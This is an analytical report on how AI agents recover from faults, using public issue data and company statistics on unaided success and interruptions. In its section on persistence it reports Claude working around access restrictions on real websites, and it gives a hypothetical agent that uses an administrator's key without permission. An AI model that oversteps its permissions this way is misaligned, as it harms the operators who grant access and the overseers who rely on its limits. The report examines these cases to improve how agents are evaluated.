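| Undo, retries, automatic checks and isolation from the rest of the computer | 54 | 4 | 23 | 27 |
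| All features | 128 | 19 | 45 | 64 |

Of the 64 reports in the last column, 54 describe a partial recovery and 10 were too unclear to grade. Users who restored a checkpoint typically either had to delete leftover lock files by hand first or found that the session had resumed without its settings.

These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users is a GitHub issue, and people file issues when something breaks. Suppose users restore 10,000 checkpoints and 1% of the attempts fail. If users report one in ten failures but only one in a thousand successes, the public record will contain 10 failures and about 10 successes. The feature will seem to work half the time when it actually works 99% of the time. Faults that users don't notice also go unreported. Each system counts at most once per feature, so a product with a million users has the same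 weight as one with a hundred.

The same bias affects the comparison between features. People probably mention a log mostly when it helped them find out what went wrong, which may be why none of those reports describes a failure.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals because a single case can show that a kind of failure exists. When a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent, the undo function also removed the user's own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. Going back to a checkpoint with AgentRewind clearly helped in experiments, but a test can catch failures like these only if a person or a second agent edits the same files during the run.

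None of the 38 platforms and coding harnesses can compensate for an agent's effects on outside services, for example by refunding a duplicate charge. Three of the research prototypes include this function, and it has been tested on benchmarks, but Hapuarachchi found no report of its use in real work.

### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI has better data on its own researchers' agents, because it can also count the tasks that went well. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often those agents complete a task without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided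 at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models.

Recovery probably contributed to many of these successes, since few research tasks go smoothly for hours and nobody helped the agents past the obstacles. But the figures also depend on how difficult the tasks were, how often something unexpected happened and which tasks researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that researchers' choice of tasks may have changed. The effect could be large. If an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and the share of monitoring tasks rises from a quarter to three quarters, its overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 65.5% without any improvement in the agent.

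If most training runs have no problems, an agent that always reports that everything is fine will usually be right, and the 79% for monitoring is weak evidence that agents are good at noticing surprises. OpenAI would have to score the runs with problems separately to measure how well agents notice them.

The October success rates also fall more slowly with task length than they would under a constant hazard. If the tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, success should drop from 46% to about 21% (0.46²), but it was 35%. The mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain this difference, and researchers may delegate a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it, so the difference doesn't show that agents recover better late in a task.

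OpenAI reported earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A success rate can therefore include a lot of human help. If an agent succeeds at 60 of 100 such tasks and someone steps in during 33 of the 60, its success rate is 60%, but it finished only 27% of the tasks by itself. An AI classifier judged the outcomes in OpenAI's data, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. That may exclude many runs with silent faults, because it is hard to tell whether their results are correct.

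The September report also contains indirect evidence of how well agents handle broken infrastructure. OpenAI's staff say that agents are excellent at troubleshooting it. Researchers now ask for help less often in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding troubleshooting sessions. Agents can apparently diagnose many faults that once needed a specialist. In these cases, though, the researcher often already knows that something is broken and can tell the agent.

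Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so this share can include work in which a person helped the agent recover. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This is a good recovery, but a measure that treats every human reply as help might not classify it as an unaided one.

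### Interruptions and takeovers

The reasons people interrupt an agent are better evidence of how well it recovers than how often they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

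Experienced users supervise the agent differently from newer users, but they don't seem to get worse results from it. Newer users let every action go ahead without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Users who skip approval can't reject a bad action beforehand, so they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often agents get into trouble.

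In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. These may well be failures to recover. But in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Claude assigned these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check them.

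When a user interrupts an agent, it is also unclear whether the agent would have recovered alone. Suppose agents meet 100 surprises, recover from 60 alone and fail on 10, and users step in during the other 30. The agents' recovery rate without help could be anywhere from 60%, if they would have failed in all 30 interrupted cases, to 90%, if they would have recovered in all of them. A company could narrow this range by saving the state at each interruption and letting a copy of the agent continue in an isolated environment.

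Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better recovery could explain both changes, but so could fewer mistakes, clearer instructions or a better harness.

Agents also hand control back to users on their own. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access in 12% of cases and for approval in 11%. An agent whose payment key no longer works should also stop and ask. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

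Most of these data concern short stretches of work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The data also predate Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that automated checks would replace manual approval by default on most plans. If people now interrupt less often, they may be watching less. When a check blocks a risky action, the agent looks for another approach, which is useful only if that approach is permitted.

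### Persistence that should not count as recovery

Agents sometimes use methods that are not permitted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and servers. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for instance to reach data reserved for paying or authorised users. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

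This conduct can look exactly like recovery, because the agent notices an obstacle, works out its cause, finds another way and finishes the task. A test that rewards only completion gives the agent full credit.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 renewal jobs in which the payment service rejects the company's key. In 80 of the jobs, the agent is allowed to use the company's backup payment service. In the other 20, it can continue only by using an administrator's key without permission. Both agents complete 60 of the 80 jobs through the backup service. In the 20 jobs without a permitted way to continue, the first agent stops and reports the problem, while the second uses the administrator's key.

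| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed by a permitted route | 60 | 60 |
| Stopped because no permitted route existed | 20 | 0 |
| Completed with the administrator's key | 0 | 20 |
| Score for completion alone | 60% | 80% |
| Score for recovery | 80% | 60% |

A developer who selected or trained agents on completion alone would favour the second one. The problem wouldn't show up in the customer records, because all the renewals are correct, so the oracle also needs a log of which keys and services the agent used, stored where the agent can't alter it.

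The tester has to decide before the run which obstacles are faults and which are restrictions, and the agent needs a fair chance to tell them apart. For example, a limit on what a download tool can fetch might be a security rule or an outdated setting. If the instructions don't make this clear, the agent should ask, and the tester should give it credit for asking.

Statistics from real use have the same weakness. If a classifier scores a research task only by its result, it will count a run that got around an access restriction as an unaided success. A rise in unaided success could then come partly from agents becoming more willing to ignore restrictions.

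### Real surprises without a control

Reports from agents in use include surprises that no tester thought of, and the agents have less reason to suspect a test. But these reports lack a clean control run. Public complaints and incident reports also leave out runs where nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often surprises occur.

Companies that run agents could supply much of what is missing. Their harnesses could record every run, its announced faults, any human interventions and the final outcome. Silent faults would not appear in these records, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the runs that agents reported as complete. If 6 out of 300 were wrong, the rate of false success among such runs would probably be between 1% and 4%.

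A real outage can also serve as a rough experiment, because it hits whichever agents are running at the time. If agents normally complete 80% of renewal jobs, but only 50% of those under way when the payment service goes down, the outage has cut the success rate by three eighths. The company would have to compare jobs of similar length, since a job that takes all night is much more likely than a ten-minute job to be caught in an outage, and also more likely to fail without one.
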